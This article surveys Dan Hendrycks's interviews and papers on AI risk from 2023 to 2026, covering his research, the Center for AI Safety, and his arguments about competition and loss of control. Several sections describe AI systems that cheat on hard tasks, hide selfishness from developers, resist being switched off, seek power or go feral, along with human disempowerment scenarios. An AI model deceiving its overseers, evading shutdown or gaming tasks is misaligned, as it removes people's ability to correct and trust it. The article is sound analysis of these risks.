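# Dan Hendrycks's interviews on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

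## Who is Dan Hendrycks, and where has he spoken about AI risk?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on AI risks that would affect whole societies rather than single users. Researchers know him for a small mathematical function used in many large neural networks and for several of the tests that developers use to compare language models. He became more widely known in May 2023, when CAIS published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction, signed by the heads of leading AI companies. He has since explained his views in long podcast interviews, in the press and on public panels. For most of that time he also advised AI companies on safety.

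### Research career

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri. He earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song advised his doctorate, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from a Singapore conference on AI.

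His best-known technical contribution dates from 2016, when he was still an undergraduate. It is an activation function, the step in a neural network that determines how much of each neuron's signal passes on to the next layer. The usual choice at the time was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive input x through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In other words, it multiplies x by a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Hendrycks replaced the jump with a smooth curve:

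GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x. For an input of 1, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) gives about 0.84, where ReLU gives 1. For an input of −1, it gives about −0.16, where ReLU gives 0. The two functions are almost the same far from zero. BERT and GPT-3, two influential language models, use GELU.

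Hendrycks described how he discovered the GELU activation function in The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. He came upon it in the first week of his first internship. Before turning to safety, he wanted to publish one ordinary paper to show that he could do the work. Smooth transitions had tended to beat sharp ones in machine learning, as they do in audio filtering, so he reasoned by analogy that a smooth function might improve on ReLU, which has a sharp kink at zero. He did not claim to know why GELU works better. He told Labenz that deep learning is driven by performance rather than understanding, and that the underlying reasons are largely out of reach.

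Much of his later work consists of benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. He first measured how badly image classifiers fail on corrupted pictures, then moved to language. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. MATH has problems from mathematics competitions. Humanity's Last Exam, a collaboration with the data company Scale AI, followed in January 2025. It contains very hard questions gathered from specialists in many fields.

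Other tests measure dangerous knowledge directly. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research*, a dated catalogue of its papers, lists a March 2024 paper with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A test of practical virology came out in April 2025. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a written interview for a fellowship programme that funds him, Hendrycks described how his team built it. Doctoral students in virology at Harvard and MIT photographed their benches and petri dishes, told a model what they were trying to do, and asked what to do next. The catalogue's latest paper, from September 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult.

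### The Center for AI Safety and the extinction statement

Hendrycks founded CAIS, a nonprofit, with Oliver Zhang in 2022. It does its own research and also tries to enlarge the field. It lends computing power to outside safety researchers, offers an online course and has run a fellowship for philosophers. A sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, campaigns on legislation. CAIS had more than a dozen employees in September 2023, when Time magazine put Hendrycks on its first list of influential people in AI.

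On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the statement that made it famous. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same worldwide priority as other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. By Time's count, more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

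The one-sentence statement could attract so many signatures partly because it contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. People who disagree on all of these could sign it, so the signatures are evidence of shared concern but not of agreement with Hendrycks's own account, which was already more specific. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, an interview about the statement, he worried that people would hand more and more of society's operations to competing AI agents and then lose control of the process.

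### Company roles

Hendrycks joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as safety adviser in July 2023, the month it launched. Peters and Roth (2023) reported the appointment that month for The Verge in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. He told Time that he was recruited through an exchange that began when he wrote to Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee, to ask how the company would approach safety. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity. The terms were the same in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for the Singapore conference.

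In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, gave his pay as $12 a year, again without equity.

He also held a stake in Gray Swan AI, a company that develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. Hendrycks had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. During the debate over the bill that year, critics alleged a conflict of interest because they believed it would make companies use auditing tools. Hendrycks replied on X that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser, Goldman reported.

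Hendrycks's advisory work ended in November 2026. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) covers the New York Times's DealBook Summit, where the moderator introduced him as having advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier.

### The interviews

Hendrycks's interviews tend to follow his papers. In March 2023 he published a paper arguing that natural selection favours AI systems over humans. He discussed that subject in the first of his two long interviews with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang. He appeared on the podcast No Priors the same day and on several other podcasts within the month.

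The link is closest in the second FLI episode. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, had sorted the dangers that June into four categories:

- malicious use, in which people deliberately employ AI to cause mass harm;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or states to build and deploy AI faster than each would choose to alone;
- organizational risk, the chance of a catastrophic accident that comes from weak safety practice inside a developer;
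- rogue AI, a system that pursues goals of its own against human interests.

The Future of Life Institute's interview *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers the same four risks in the same order, according to its timestamps. Hendrycks discusses bioengineering, AI agents and the prevention of autocracy for about 21 minutes, races among corporations and militaries for 14, and safer organisations for 20. After a section on open-source models and his textbook, he discusses rogue AI and related topics, such as deception and power-seeking, for some 35 minutes, about a quarter of the conversation.

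The written records of these appearances vary in completeness. The fullest is the Cognitive Revolution transcript, which names the speakers throughout but gets some technical terms wrong. GELU appears as "JELU", and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a type of neural network, as "Makarov Arnold Networks". Such errors are typical of speech-recognition software, and readers should check any unusual term before quoting it. The page is undated, but the conversation must have taken place in the autumn of 2024, because Labenz discussed a paper from August of that year and plans for Humanity's Last Exam, and introduced Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI without mentioning the Scale AI post he took up in November.

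Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also provides a transcript with named speakers for *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). The research organisation FAR.AI does the same for *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (Hendrycks, 2023), a workshop talk from 26 February 2023 in which Hendrycks was already discussing automation, persuasive AI and bioweapons.

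The publishers' pages have show notes for other episodes, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans*, the second FLI conversation, and No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025). Notes with timestamps are good evidence of what he discussed and for how long, but poor evidence of what he argued. The description of Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Rising Risks* is shorter than these notes. Constantin's article on the DealBook panel gives a journalist's selection of remarks from a conversation among Hendrycks and four executives.

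| Date | Appearance | Host | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute, first episode | Gus Docker | over 2 h 12 min | corporate AI race, evolution applied to AI, deception, interpreting AI systems |
| 3 November 2023 | Future of Life Institute, second episode | Gus Docker | 2 h 7 min | xAI, the four categories of risk, open-source models, reading a model's internal states |
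| Autumn 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz | 2 h 37 min | GELU, benchmarks, scaling, jailbreaks, open source, chip bans, the extinction statement |
| 5 March 2025 | No Priors | Sarah Guo | 36 min | safety work in large companies, weaponisation, deterrence between states, security of AI chips |
| March 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Alex Kantrowitz | 1 h 15 min | virology, hacking, runaway AI progress, international arms race |
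| 20 March 2025 | Lawfare Daily | Kevin Frazier | – | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| 18 November 2026 | DealBook Summit panel, as Constantin reported it | Michael Barbaro | – | a pause on the largest training runs, regulation after the US midterms, Anthropic's safety plans |

In 2025, Hendrycks also gave podcast interviews to NonZero on 5 March, ChinaTalk and the Washington Times later that month, Machine Learning Street Talk in August, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in November.

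Newspaper and magazine coverage adds more personal detail. *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (Scharfenberg, 2023), a Boston Globe profile published that July, describes him as an evangelical turned computer scientist. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's list of media coverage includes two more interviews from the summer of 2024, one with a headline about "sleepwalking" into an AI takeover. The written AI2050 interview is undated but probably from the following winter. It lists him as an adviser to Scale AI, and in it he describes the virology test as still under way.

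### Terms that recur in the interviews

Hendrycks talks about both catastrophic and existential risk, which are easy to confuse. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people or destroys institutions on a very large scale. An existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. Hendrycks spoke to Time of a catastrophe that could kill "all or most of humanity", a phrase that covers both kinds of risk, since humanity might recover if some people survived.

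An existential disaster also does not require any deaths. In the AI2050 interview, Hendrycks described a society that automates its whole economy and leaves every important decision to AI, and asked whether that would already count as human disempowerment. He thought mass automation would more likely than not arrive within about 20 years, and that humans would probably not control all influential AI systems by then. Readers cannot compare a forecast like this with another person's estimate of the chance of extinction until both people have said which outcomes they count.

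The other distinction is between a model's safety and its general capabilities, the broad competence that makes it better at most tasks. By his own account, Hendrycks spent one week working on capabilities, which produced GELU, and has worked on safety ever since. General capabilities closely track computing power. He told Labenz that his team had plotted the benchmark scores of various open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, against the computation used to train them, and had found a correlation of roughly 95%. If scores on a supposed safety test rise with computation in the same way, the test may be measuring little more than a model's size.

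Safety and general ability do not always improve together. A study that CAIS published in March 2025 measured whether a model's beliefs are accurate separately from whether it states them truthfully under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The CAIS researchers who wrote the weapons questions also developed a training method to remove dangerous knowledge, which lowers a model's score on those questions and leaves its general abilities largely intact.

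CAIS has made the distinction a rule for its own work, and does not pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. The rule is harder to apply to benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, which the catalogue lists as a capability benchmark. A test does not itself make a model more capable, but developers also use tests as targets.

Safety in this sense is broader than alignment, the effort to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. A 2021 paper by Hendrycks and three co-authors listed alignment as one of four research problems in safety. The others were robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual conditions), monitoring (detecting hazards) and systemic safety (addressing the dangers of deployment). Under this definition, a model that follows instructions perfectly could still be unsafe if its user wanted help building a weapon.

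## Why does he expect AI development to end badly?

Hendrycks expects trouble mainly from competition. He argues that companies and states that hand more work to AI outperform those that hold back, so people gradually give up control even though few of them want that outcome. He first made this case at length as an argument about evolution, then restated it as one about races between companies and between militaries.

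### The evolution argument

The first Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode is largely about evolution. According to the timestamps in FLI's notes, Hendrycks and his host, Gus Docker, spent about 44 of the first 51 minutes on how evolution works and why it applies to AI. The best source for the arguments is the paper behind the episode, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which sets them out in full. Hendrycks (2024) condensed them into lecture slides with the same title.

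He starts from the point that natural selection does not need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all of them:

- Variation: developers build many systems, and users adapt them to different jobs, with different goals and limits.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adjust or imitate what already works. Even a model trained from scratch reuses a successful design and much of the same data.
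- Differential fitness: some systems spread more than others, because buyers prefer those that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to do without.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. Leaving out any changes that happen during copying, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. Suppose half of all AI agents never break the law and the other half only avoid getting caught. If each agent in the second group leaves 1.1 copies for every copy a law-abiding agent leaves, that group's share rises from 50% to 52.4% after one generation and to about 87% after 20. The size of the shift depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and Hendrycks thinks AI generations could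 become extremely short.

In Hendrycks's example, less responsible companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the weaker rule has every option that a law-abiding agent has, and sometimes a more profitable one. He expects selection to favour other bad traits for similar reasons. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent that its owner can't easily switch off will probably stay in use, and one that gathers money and influence will be better at the tasks its owner sets.

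Meanwhile, people hand over decisions to AI. At first they check its work carefully. After months or years without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so companies drop them. They start giving their systems vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors. In the second FLI episode, Hendrycks described the end state as "nominal control", in which humans are formally in charge but depend on a system that moves too fast for them to direct.

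Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn from data and are far harder to understand, but developers switched to them because they perform better. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish machines.

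Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of others, whatever it intends. By that standard, an AI that puts people out of work is often selfish, even if it has no concept of people. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because many ordinary labour-saving programs would qualify.

Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might cooperate with people as animals do with one another, but he thinks the mechanisms behind animal cooperation would fail between AI systems and people. Returning favours would benefit an AI system only while humans had something to offer, and they would have less and less. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, but AI systems would have far more in common with one another than with humans. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might leave humans out.

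Hendrycks expects many AI systems to wear away human influence gradually, unlike an older picture of AI risk in which a flaw in training produces one fanatical system that suddenly wipes everyone out. He thinks some misalignment is inevitable and that its extent depends on how intense the competition is. He claims only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force.

### Breeding or natural selection?

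In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but selection has made most of them meek because breeders do not breed from dogs that attack people, and often kill those dogs. In the Price equation, the direction of selection depends on which trait goes with leaving more copies, and a breeder can decide that.

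Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems fit this definition because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, using a broad one that includes breeding to show that natural selection applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They add that developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes AI development even less like evolution in nature.

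Hendrycks had answered much of this in advance, in an appendix. He wrote that developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, even though they may seem to choose freely, so natural selection acts through their choices. A developer who selects for unselfish AI may lose to one who does not. And once society relies on a system, it may be too late to select against its bad traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference between blind and deliberate selection matters a great deal for predicting whether AI will be selfish, though it may not matter much to biological theory.

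In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, Boudry (2025) gives examples from industry. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Nuclear power also became much safer because the public feared radiation. Boudry argues that rival states want powerful AI but not AI that turns on its makers.

The airline example works because a crash kills the airline's own customers and is hard to hide. It is less reassuring about an agent that makes money for its owner by quietly breaking the law, because the harm falls on other people. It also fails where buyers cannot tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. In those cases the breeder selects for the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines.

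Boudry and Friederich's argument about deception is stronger. A system that understood how developers were selecting it could hide its selfishness from them, but only if it was already selfish. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. But they agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems very dangerous if the systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Boudry says that reading Hendrycks made him take such scenarios more seriously.

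The criticism weakens the claim that AI will become selfish more than it weakens the claim that people will hand over control. Even if AI systems were perfectly docile, companies could delegate one decision after another to them until nobody could take the decisions back. Hendrycks relied mostly on the second claim when he returned to the podcast.

### Four sources of risk

In the November 2023 episode, Hendrycks traced each of his four categories of risk to a different cause: malicious use to intent, organizational risk to accidents, the AI race to the situation developers are in, and rogue AI to the AI system itself. He and his colleagues had already included the evolution argument in their overview of these four risks.

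He complained that people who worried about AI a decade earlier had fixated on rogue AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he blamed the influence of a few early thinkers and a community that drove away people concerned about malicious use by treating it as a distraction. Their typical scenario was a laboratory that suddenly has a godlike AI and must make it obey, so they looked for a direct path from one machine to human extinction and for a perfect technical solution.

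Hendrycks prefers to ask what raises the probability of disaster, rather than only what could directly cause extinction. His main example is a third world war, which might not kill everyone but would push states to automate their weapons quickly, with little time to make them reliable.

Hendrycks also criticised the community's arguments directly. One well-known argument is that an AI with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps with almost anything. He replied that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and be risky. Seeking power is also different from seeking domination. States build up power to protect themselves, and a state that tries to dominate the rest meets resistance.

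He still expects some AI systems to seek power, for more ordinary reasons. People, especially in armies, will give them goals that require it. A system that works for criminals, or that someone has released from human control, cannot call the police, so it has a reason to build its own defences. And someone who wants to destroy humanity could instruct an AI to try.

The race worries him most of the four, though as director of CAIS he tries to keep projects going on all of them. He thinks it fairly likely that humans will become a "second-class species" if companies and countries do not control their competition, and that extinction would probably follow, perhaps long afterwards. Two months earlier, he had told Time that the company laboratories might be "a bit of a distraction", because the most dangerous competition would be between militaries.

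### Why a military might accept a 5% risk

Hendrycks argued that warnings alone would not stop a military race. In his example, everyone agrees that powerful AI weapons carry a 5% chance of escaping human control, but a military that expects near-certain defeat without them accepts that risk. He guessed that it might refuse at around 30%, so raising the world's estimate from 2% to 5% would not change its decision. He compared this to nuclear weapons, which states built despite the danger of annihilation because they feared certain destruction without them.

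The military is comparing two expected losses. It will build the weapons if

p × C < q × D

where p is the chance of losing control, C is how bad that would be, q is the chance of defeat without the weapons, and D is how bad defeat would be. If defeat is certain (q = 1) and no better than losing control (C = D), it makes sense to accept any risk below 100%. A military that refuses at 30% must therefore regard losing control as about 3.3 times as bad as defeat. Hendrycks did not say where his 30% came from, and a government that cared less about the rest of humanity would have a higher limit.

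The risks also add up across countries. If two rivals each accept an independent 5% risk of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%, and with five countries it is about 23%. Each government's choice may be sensible from its own point of view, but together they expose everyone to a danger that none of them would have accepted alone.

A government's decision can change if p goes up or if q comes down. Hendrycks concludes that persuading people of the danger is not enough, and that countries also need to change the incentives, for instance through treaties or deterrence that make it safer to hold back. That seems right as long as leaders believe the risk is 5% or 10%. But he had told Time that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure covers the whole race rather than one country's weapons, so it is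 not directly comparable to the 5% or 10%. Still, a military that shared his view of the danger might well refuse, going by his own example, so persuasion may matter more than he allows.

### The virology forecast

Biological weapons were one of Hendrycks's main reasons for writing the 2023 overview of AI risks. He told Docker that in 2022 nobody was talking about how AI might help people make them. He estimates the danger by multiplying the number of people with the skill and access to make a weapon that could destroy civilisation by the fraction of them who would want to. He said that perhaps 30,000 people, those with doctorates in virology, could make one now, and that they have little reason to do it. A chatbot with the same knowledge, he said, could "add several zeros" to the number of people able to make one.

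Adding three zeros would raise the number of people able to start a pandemic from 30,000 to 30 million. If one person in a million wanted to start one, the expected number both willing and able would rise from 0.03 to 30. But this calculation treats a beginner with expert advice as equal to an expert, and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Docker objected that chatbots learn from material already online. Hendrycks answered that the most dangerous information is not online. He worried about a model that knew as much as a specialist and could also reason through problems, and he guessed that GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 might be capable enough. He thought a pandemic created with such a model's help could bring down civilisation, though it would be hard for one to kill everyone.

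By March 2025 he saw the problem as a present one. The notes for his Big Technology Podcast interview describe the virology expertise of AI models as "an immediate concern". A practical virology test that his team helped build came out the following month. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that AI models scored 45% on it, compared with 22% for top human virologists answering questions in their own specialities. OpenAI released GPT-5 that year, so Hendrycks's forecast was about right on expert knowledge.

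The result matters because the test covers laboratory troubleshooting. Specialists had long taken comfort in the idea that such hands-on knowledge was hard to get from a computer. Wiblin also describes Anthropic research in which PhD-level biologists did meaningfully better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and the benefit grew with each generation of models. This research shows that AI makes experts more capable, but Hendrycks's added zeros depend on how much it helps non-experts.

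### His stated probabilities of catastrophe

AI researchers often use p(doom) to mean their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks's own figure appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies a book on AI risk. His estimate for an arms race comes from the Time profile.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
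|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | about 20% | p(doom), as he recalled it in 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2023 | above 80% | p(doom) | If Anyone Builds It |
| September 2023 | 80% | a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity, if there is an international AI arms race | Time |

The 5% and 30% in the military example are hypothetical, and the 20 to 30% he mentioned in the same interview was Elon Musk's estimate, so none of these figures belong on this list.

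Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom rose from 20% in 2021 to more than 80% in 2023. The 2023 figure is the highest in the collection, where Daniel Kokotajlo gives 70% and Yoshua Bengio about 20%. None of these figures is a measurement, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

If Anyone Builds It cautions about using a single number for the probability of catastrophe. One person may give a high figure because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but will not. Hendrycks is closer to the second position, since he regards the AI race as the main danger and thinks countries could still cooperate.

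His two estimates from 2023 are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same outcome. If an arms race brings an 80% risk and avoiding one brings a lower risk, the overall risk must be below 80%, not above it. He may have been rounding, or he may have been estimating the risk of different outcomes. The figure he gave Time was for mass death, while p(doom) can include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

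## What does he want researchers and AI companies to do?

Hendrycks wants safety researchers to work on problems that making models smarter will not solve on its own, and he wants companies to protect their models with many separate safeguards. He has held both views since at least 2023, but his relationship with the companies has changed more. He advised several of them for over three years, then stopped and helped lead a public campaign against Anthropic.

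### A rule for safety research

In the November 2023 Future of Life Institute interview, Hendrycks said that people at AI companies often confuse making a model safer with making it more capable. He thought a fair share of the companies' safety teams were working only on capabilities.

Hendrycks thinks work should count as safety research only if the researchers show, with measurements, that it does not also raise general capabilities. A language model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at history and accounting, and he put the correlation between such skills at 80 to 90%. So if researchers give a model a new skill because it sounds useful for safety, they have probably just made the model more capable in general. A plausible argument is not enough, because machine learning is too hard to predict. For example, training image models on pictures of fractals makes them more robust,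 and he said he had no idea why.

Hendrycks named three kinds of safety research that do not improve a model's general capabilities. Unlearning removes specific knowledge from a model, such as how to hack or make a pathogen, without making it smarter at anything else. Making a model robust to deliberate attacks takes a lot of computation and uses up some of the model's capacity, so it tends to lower general performance. The third is transparency, the study of what happens inside a model. Hendrycks said that no advance in transparency had ever led to an advance in capabilities, and that he would stop counting it as safety work if that changed.

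The correlation is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because it comes from comparing different models and mostly reflects bigger models doing better at everything. It does not show that improving one skill in a given model will improve the others. Even with a correlation of 0.8, general ability would account for 64% of the variation in a score (0.8 squared), leaving 36% to other factors. But Hendrycks uses the figure only as a starting assumption, which a researcher can overturn with data.

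The rule also has a drawback, since it excludes work that makes a model much safer and slightly more capable. Hendrycks accepts that safety and capability are linked. A model with more common sense, for instance, better understands what people value. The best defence of the rule is that companies will pay for anything that improves their products, so charities and universities can do more good by working on problems that companies neglect. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) follows the rule, and its *Research Projects* page gives the aim as improving safety "differentially", meaning relative to capabilities.

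### OpenAI's automated researcher

Hendrycks's main example of the confusion was OpenAI's plan, announced in July 2023, to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research. OpenAI would then run it on a huge scale to work out how to control superintelligence. Hendrycks replied that alignment research is not a separate skill, so a system good at it would be good at other research too, and its owner could easily switch it to making AI more capable. He still expected OpenAI to do useful safety research on transparency and robustness.

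There is a serious case for the plan. People cannot reliably check the work of systems much smarter than they are, and if AI speeds up capabilities research anyway, safety research done only by humans will fall behind. OpenAI also argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise a system of roughly human ability. Hendrycks rejects OpenAI's view that the system would need that ability only in the relevant fields. But even if he is right, a general research system could still do a great deal for safety if its owner gave it enough computing power for that work.

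OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point, but the team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), by a former Anthropic researcher, describes the leading companies as racing to build AI that can improve itself, which is close to the switch Hendrycks had warned about.

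### Looking inside models

Hendrycks's own work on transparency uses a method called representation engineering. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and look for a pattern that separates them. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at some layer, a long list of numbers. The vector v is the direction associated with honesty, and α sets how far to move h in that direction. A positive α should make the model more honest, and a negative one should make it lie.

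The main alternative, mechanistic interpretability, starts from single neurons and the connections between them. In the 2023 interview, Hendrycks compared it to explaining the economy with particle physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. One neuron might detect a whisker at a 27-degree angle, but someone who understood millions of such neurons would still not understand the whole system. Honesty also does not seem to be located in any one neuron. He said his approach had only recently become possible, because the internal states of older models such as GPT-2 were too incoherent.

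Hendrycks was hopeful but not certain. He conceded that a pattern that looks like honesty could have something deceptive behind it, and suggested breaking such patterns into smaller parts to check. He also proposed judging success by whether researchers can read out of a model facts that no individual person knows.

In the autumn of 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that his doubts about explaining GELU also applied to many of his other methods, and that there are "limits to what inspection can unearth". He also became more critical of mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 he wanted researchers to pursue several approaches, but in a May 2025 essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, he and Laura Hiscott called the search for a mechanistic explanation of AI misguided. His own method fits this view fairly well, since it can be useful without fully explaining a model.

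### Spreading the bets

In the 2023 interview, Docker asked how a philanthropist or government could pay for safety research at the top AI companies. Hendrycks advised spending the money elsewhere. Each company's safety research follows the vision of one or two leaders, so funding the companies means making only two or three bets. Many university professors could do the work, but they lack the computers to experiment on large models.

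CAIS runs a shared computing cluster for academics. Hendrycks prefers this to giving them grants, because CAIS can turn away projects that have too little to do with safety, whereas a professor might spend a grant on something else. He wanted the cluster to support a mix of research on transparency, robustness, unlearning and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). At the time it could serve only a small number of professors, and he said it could use orders of magnitude more money.

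This spreads the work across many researchers, but CAIS still decides what counts as safety. If its rule about capabilities excludes a promising idea, nobody can pursue it on the cluster.

### Layered defences

Hendrycks does not expect any single safeguard to be reliable. He uses the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. He calls the model somewhat outdated but easy to explain. To stop customers from using a model to make a biological weapon, he suggested that a company could:

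1. remove virology from the training data;
2. block dangerous requests with a filter;
3. check the model's answers with a second filter;
4. screen any data that customers use to retrain the model;
5. run an unlearning step on the retrained model before handing it back.

The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose there are four layers, and each stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. But if an attack that beats the first layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, one in 80 gets through. Two filters built in the same way may have the same weakness, so adding a different kind of defence usually helps more than adding another filter.

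Companies also need a culture in which people take safety seriously enough to build these layers. Hendrycks recommended a chief risk officer, an internal audit committee, good channels for whistleblowers and careful study of near misses. He worried that chief executives could often decide alone whether to release a model, because a board's main power is to fire them. Two weeks after the episode came out, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

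He also warned against deliberately building a power-seeking AI to study it or to alarm the public, because the researchers might not be careful or skilled enough to contain it. He compared such work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to learn about them.

Hendrycks did not expect companies to do enough voluntarily. They have a business reason to prevent theft of their models, but protecting against a rare catastrophe slows them down and does not improve their next product.

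### Open-weight models

Hendrycks was fairly relaxed about open-weight models in 2023. Meta had released Llama 2 that July, and he thought the benefits of the release outweighed the downsides. Researchers could study the model, and he thought some limited harm might push society to prepare for worse. On the day of the interview, news had come out that North Korea was using AI to find flaws in software. He guessed that the model might be Llama 2, but still thought the benefits of releasing it were greater.

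He said the same argument could cover a Llama 3 trained with ten times as much computation as Llama 2. He was unsure about anything larger, because it might help people make biological weapons or be much better at hacking. Meta soon passed that point. The largest Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, used more than 40 times as much computation as the largest Llama 2. This estimate assumes that training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion.

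Open weights also remove several of the layers listed above. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the company's filters, so only the safeguards inside the model remain, and users can often remove those by retraining it. In 2024 Hendrycks and his colleagues published a training method meant to make this harder. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz suggested that, with this work, companies like Meta might be able to release models with durable built-in safeguards. Open-weight releases could then be acceptable, but that would depend on making safeguards hard to remove. This problem has become more urgent since 2025, when AI models outscored expert virologists on the test that Hendrycks's team helped build.

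### xAI and his company ties

Hendrycks told Docker in 2023 that Elon Musk worried about people losing a shared sense of reality and wanted xAI to build AI that sought the truth. At other times Musk had spoken of preserving human autonomy or increasing the happiness of civilisation. Musk put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20 to 30%, so Hendrycks guessed that Musk took the risk more seriously than the leader of any other major developer. But how xAI would reduce that risk was "still to be determined".

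Hendrycks predicted that xAI would probably be one of the three main AI companies in 2024 or 2025, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI built competitive models in 2025, but by the end of 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He was right that a new company could catch up quickly, but he left Anthropic out of his top three.

Critics of his company ties have focused on money, above all his stake in Gray Swan. His promise to sell it and his token pay elsewhere deal with the financial conflict, but a well-known safety adviser can make a company look more responsible than it is, even if he works for nothing.

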